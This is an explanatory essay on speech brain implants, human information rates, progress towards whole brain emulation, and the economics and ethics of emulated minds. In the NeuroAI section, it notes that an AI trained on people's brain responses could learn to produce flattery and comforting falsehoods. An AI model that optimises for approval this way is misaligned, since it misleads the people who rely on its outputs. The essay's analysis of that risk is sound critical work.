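Harrell reached the study's headline accuracy of over 99% at a different speed, about 31 words per minute, when he read sentences from a screen and voiced them. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he managed 50 words per minute at 96.5% accuracy. In daily use he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct, fixed another 13% himself and called 26% "mostly correct". That last rating could be generous, since he gave it to "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

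Other implants have been slower or less accurate. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one that types about 22 words per minute. Another reached 78, but *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that it got a quarter of the words wrong. Jones (2026) points out in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that accuracy scores usually count only the words a system supports, so they can overstate how much of a person's intended speech gets through.

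The table compares these speeds with ordinary communication. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the speed for smartphones. The last column uses a method from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English text carries about one bit per character because much of it is predictable. At five characters per word, 120 words per minute is 10 bits per second.

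| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second, ignoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3 |
| Harrell's implant in daily use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant above | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable speech | 160 | 13 |

A healthy person would therefore lose speed by switching to an implant, and would need brain surgery. Harrell's system also needs a wired connection through the skin and about 20 minutes of setup each day. A fully implanted wireless device would remove the wire, and in September 2026 Paradromics announced that a first participant had used one to choose and speak her own words.

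### Whether more bandwidth would help people keep up with AI

These speech implants read the brain's commands to the speech muscles, so they can hardly be much faster than speech. Decoding imagined words might avoid that limit, but it is much less reliable. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoders with a large vocabulary got 26% to 54% of imagined words wrong.

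Even a perfect decoder may not help much if the person's own thinking is the bottleneck, as Zheng and Meister argue it is. In one of their examples, a contestant who set a recent record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. That is close to the rate for typing, although he barely used his hands while studying the cube.

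The figure of 10 bits per second is rough, since the activities in the survey range from about 5 to 50, and it covers only deliberate tasks. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

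Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a signal a computer can decode isn't necessarily something the person means to say, because a brain may prepare a word and then reject it. An interface that sent every prepared word would be faster but would no longer express only what its user meant. If the user has to confirm each word, the speed is limited by how fast the user can decide. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that an interface could tap.

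By comparison, an 8-billion-parameter language model can write up to about 9,000 words per minute on one H100 chip, and its owner can run thousands of copies. No plausible improvement in implants would close that gap. But people don't need to match an AI system's speed to direct it, just as a minister can set off a great deal of work in a department with a few words. Checking the results is harder, because it depends on reading and judgement. Speech implants currently only send information out of the brain, and Jiang doubts that stimulation could install a skill such as piano playing, because the skill depends on the player's own hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes.

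Ultrasound could make interfaces less invasive. Functional ultrasound tracks the changes in blood flow that follow the activity of neurons after a delay. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of a large survey of the field, says the method can resolve details smaller than a tenth of a millimetre in rodents. A cube of mouse brain a tenth of a millimetre wide still contains around 160 neurons on average, so the method measures groups of neurons rather than individual ones. In 2023 researchers at Caltech used ultrasound to let monkeys choose between up to eight directions by planning a movement. Each choice conveys at most three bits. Duettmann mentions Forest Neurotech, which is developing ultrasound devices to monitor and treat neurological and psychiatric conditions. This is a more realistic use for now than faster conversation with AI.

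Paradromics' chief executive describes its implant as a conduit between human intention and AI. If the implant worked with only one company's model, its user would depend on that company more than smartphone owners depend on their phone's maker.

### What an emulation has to copy

Whole brain emulation would add minds instead of speeding up existing ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces what a brain does through the same internal causes down to a chosen level of detail, from simulation, which reproduces it by any means. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably generate a false one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

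Building one requires three kinds of measurement:

- **Wiring.** Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
- **Cell properties.** Electron microscope images reveal little about which chemicals a neuron releases or which receptors it has, and these determine whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, and how strongly.
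- **Activity.** Recordings from the living brain help to set the values that the first two leave open, and later show whether the model behaves correctly.

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity first. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data on both structure and activity from the same animal are extremely rare. In people, recording most of the brain's neurons one by one seems infeasible, so a human emulation would depend on inferring neurons' behaviour from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

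### Progress from worm to mouse

The neuron counts below come from the survey's website and the rest from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, about ten times over | About half | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
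| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, simplified |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny regions, in patients | Human-sized networks without human wiring |

The fly models are the most impressive, but they leave out a lot. In one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron follows the same simple rule. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on the number of contact points in the map. This was enough to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but the model fly doesn't learn, get hungry or remember. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey and owns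 shares in a brain emulation company, but the survey describes such gaps openly. In its ratings, no model of any animal scores highly on every feature.

The number of neurons in a simulation is, by itself, a poor measure of progress towards brain emulation. Some supercomputer simulations have approached the human brain's number of neurons, but they don't contain any person's wiring, so they mainly test the computer. Progress has also been slower than some researchers predicted. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later planned to spend about €1 billion on his Human Brain Project, which produced useful tools and data but no such brain.

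The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a mouse would still cost $7 billion and a human $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse connectome of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools bring the cost of correction down to about that of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would drop to around $400–600 million, though nobody has tried the tools on more than a small piece.

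### Predicting a mouse without mapping its brain

Low-fidelity emulation models an animal's behaviour and brain activity without mapping the brain's wiring. Researchers film a mouse in its cage while recording coarse signals from its brain, then train a model to predict what the mouse and its brain will do next from the last few moments of data. The model can then run as an artificial mouse by using its own predictions as input. Netholabs is attempting this, and Foresight's prize is meant to encourage others to try.

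By the definitions above, the result would be a simulation. It might still be useful, but it can learn only what the recordings reveal. A mouse that has learned to fear a certain tone acts like any other mouse until it hears the tone. If the recordings never include the tone, the simulation is unlikely to learn the fear.

In the most encouraging related result, from 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a network on activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. The network predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots, and adapted to new mice with little extra data. This shows that a model can generalise beyond its recordings, at least for vision. Choosing whether to flee or eat involves far more of the brain than the visual cortex, as well as the animal's history.

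### Brain recordings as a training signal for AI

NeuroAI uses brain data to shape ordinary AI models. The usual method adds a penalty to the model's training:

total error = task error + λ × mismatch with the brain

λ sets how much weight the brain data get in training. Suppose two pictures produce patterns of activity with a similarity of 0.8 in a mouse's brain but 0.3 in the network. If the mismatch is measured as the squared difference, it is 0.25. Training then pushes the network to make its responses to the two pictures more alike. Zhe Li, Tolias and colleagues tried a version of this in 2019 with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Their network became better at recognising noisy images and harder to fool with deliberately altered ones.

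That is a gain in robust vision, which is much narrower than the safer AI Duettmann has in mind. She suggests recording how people's brains respond to an AI system's outputs and training it towards the outputs they respond to favourably. But people like flattery and comforting falsehoods, so the system could learn to produce those. Current training on human ratings already has this problem, and brain signals could make it worse, because a rater can stop to think before giving a score while a brain signal may arrive before the person has reflected. Large developers could use the method as easily as anyone else, so it would do little to spread power even if it worked.

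### Whether emulation would arrive in time

Duettmann's post cites predictions of something close to AGI within two to five years. It also suggests that connectome projects might lead to mouse and eventually human emulations within the next decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. This estimate fits the evidence better, because researchers still have no complete emulation of a worm.

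If those dates are right, emulated people would come too late to balance the first very capable AI systems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulation could supply more trusted human thinking during that period. For that to happen, AI progress would have to slow a lot, or AI would have to speed up neuroscience without becoming dangerous first. The second is conceivable, since AI has already cut the cost of tracing neurons. But whoever owned the best AI would then probably build the first emulations too.

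### Copies, wages and moral status

Emulations could concentrate power because their owners could copy them. A company with one excellent emulated engineer could run a thousand copies, but they would all have the same loyalties and blind spots, so they would add labour without independent judgement. In a 2010 paper on emulation and "superorganisms", Carl Shulman argued that groups of copies that trusted each other completely could outcompete ordinary organisations, and might help one group to take control.

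The hardware would favour large owners at first. A human-scale model would need an estimated 1–3 petabytes of memory, according to the survey's website. The largest AI chips in the 2025 report held 288 gigabytes each, so one emulated person would occupy roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of them, and only governments and big companies have that many to spare.

If the hardware later became cheap, low wages would become a problem. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argues that competition between copies of emulated workers would push wages down to about the cost of running one. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $40 an hour and costs $3 an hour to run. Owners make more copies as long as each brings a profit, until the wage is close to $3, which a human accountant can't live on. Hanson expects people who own land or shares to do well as the economy grows, but that wouldn't help anyone who owns neither.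 A limit on copying could hold wages up, but every owner would gain by breaking it, so somebody would have to enforce it on all of them.

Emulations might also be conscious. Duettmann wants tests that reliably distinguish a person from a mere program. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first emulation roadmap in 2008, has proposed assuming, as a precaution, that an emulation may have any mental property its original had. On that assumption, an emulated mouse could suffer, and researchers would owe it some of the care they owe a living one. An emulated human would have a claim to rights, but its owner could pause, edit or delete it at will. Giving emulations the vote would protect them, but it would also let anyone who could afford a million copies win an election.

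### What the laboratory results support

Harrell's two years with his implant are strong evidence, though from only one person, that the technology can restore a voice at home. They are not evidence that a healthy user would think faster or direct AI better. Researchers could test whether implants help people direct AI without new surgery. They could ask existing implant users to supervise AI agents, both with their implant and with other controls, and count how many of the agents' mistakes they catch each way.

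The roundworm is the best place to look for a breakthrough in emulation because it has only about 300 neurons and researchers have already mapped their wiring. A convincing test would build a model from one group of worms, give the model an experience that none of them had, and check whether it learns what living worms learn from that experience. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend perfecting emulation in small animals before attempting mammals. A failed emulation of 300 neurons would show what the models lack at a much lower cost than a failed emulation of 70 million.
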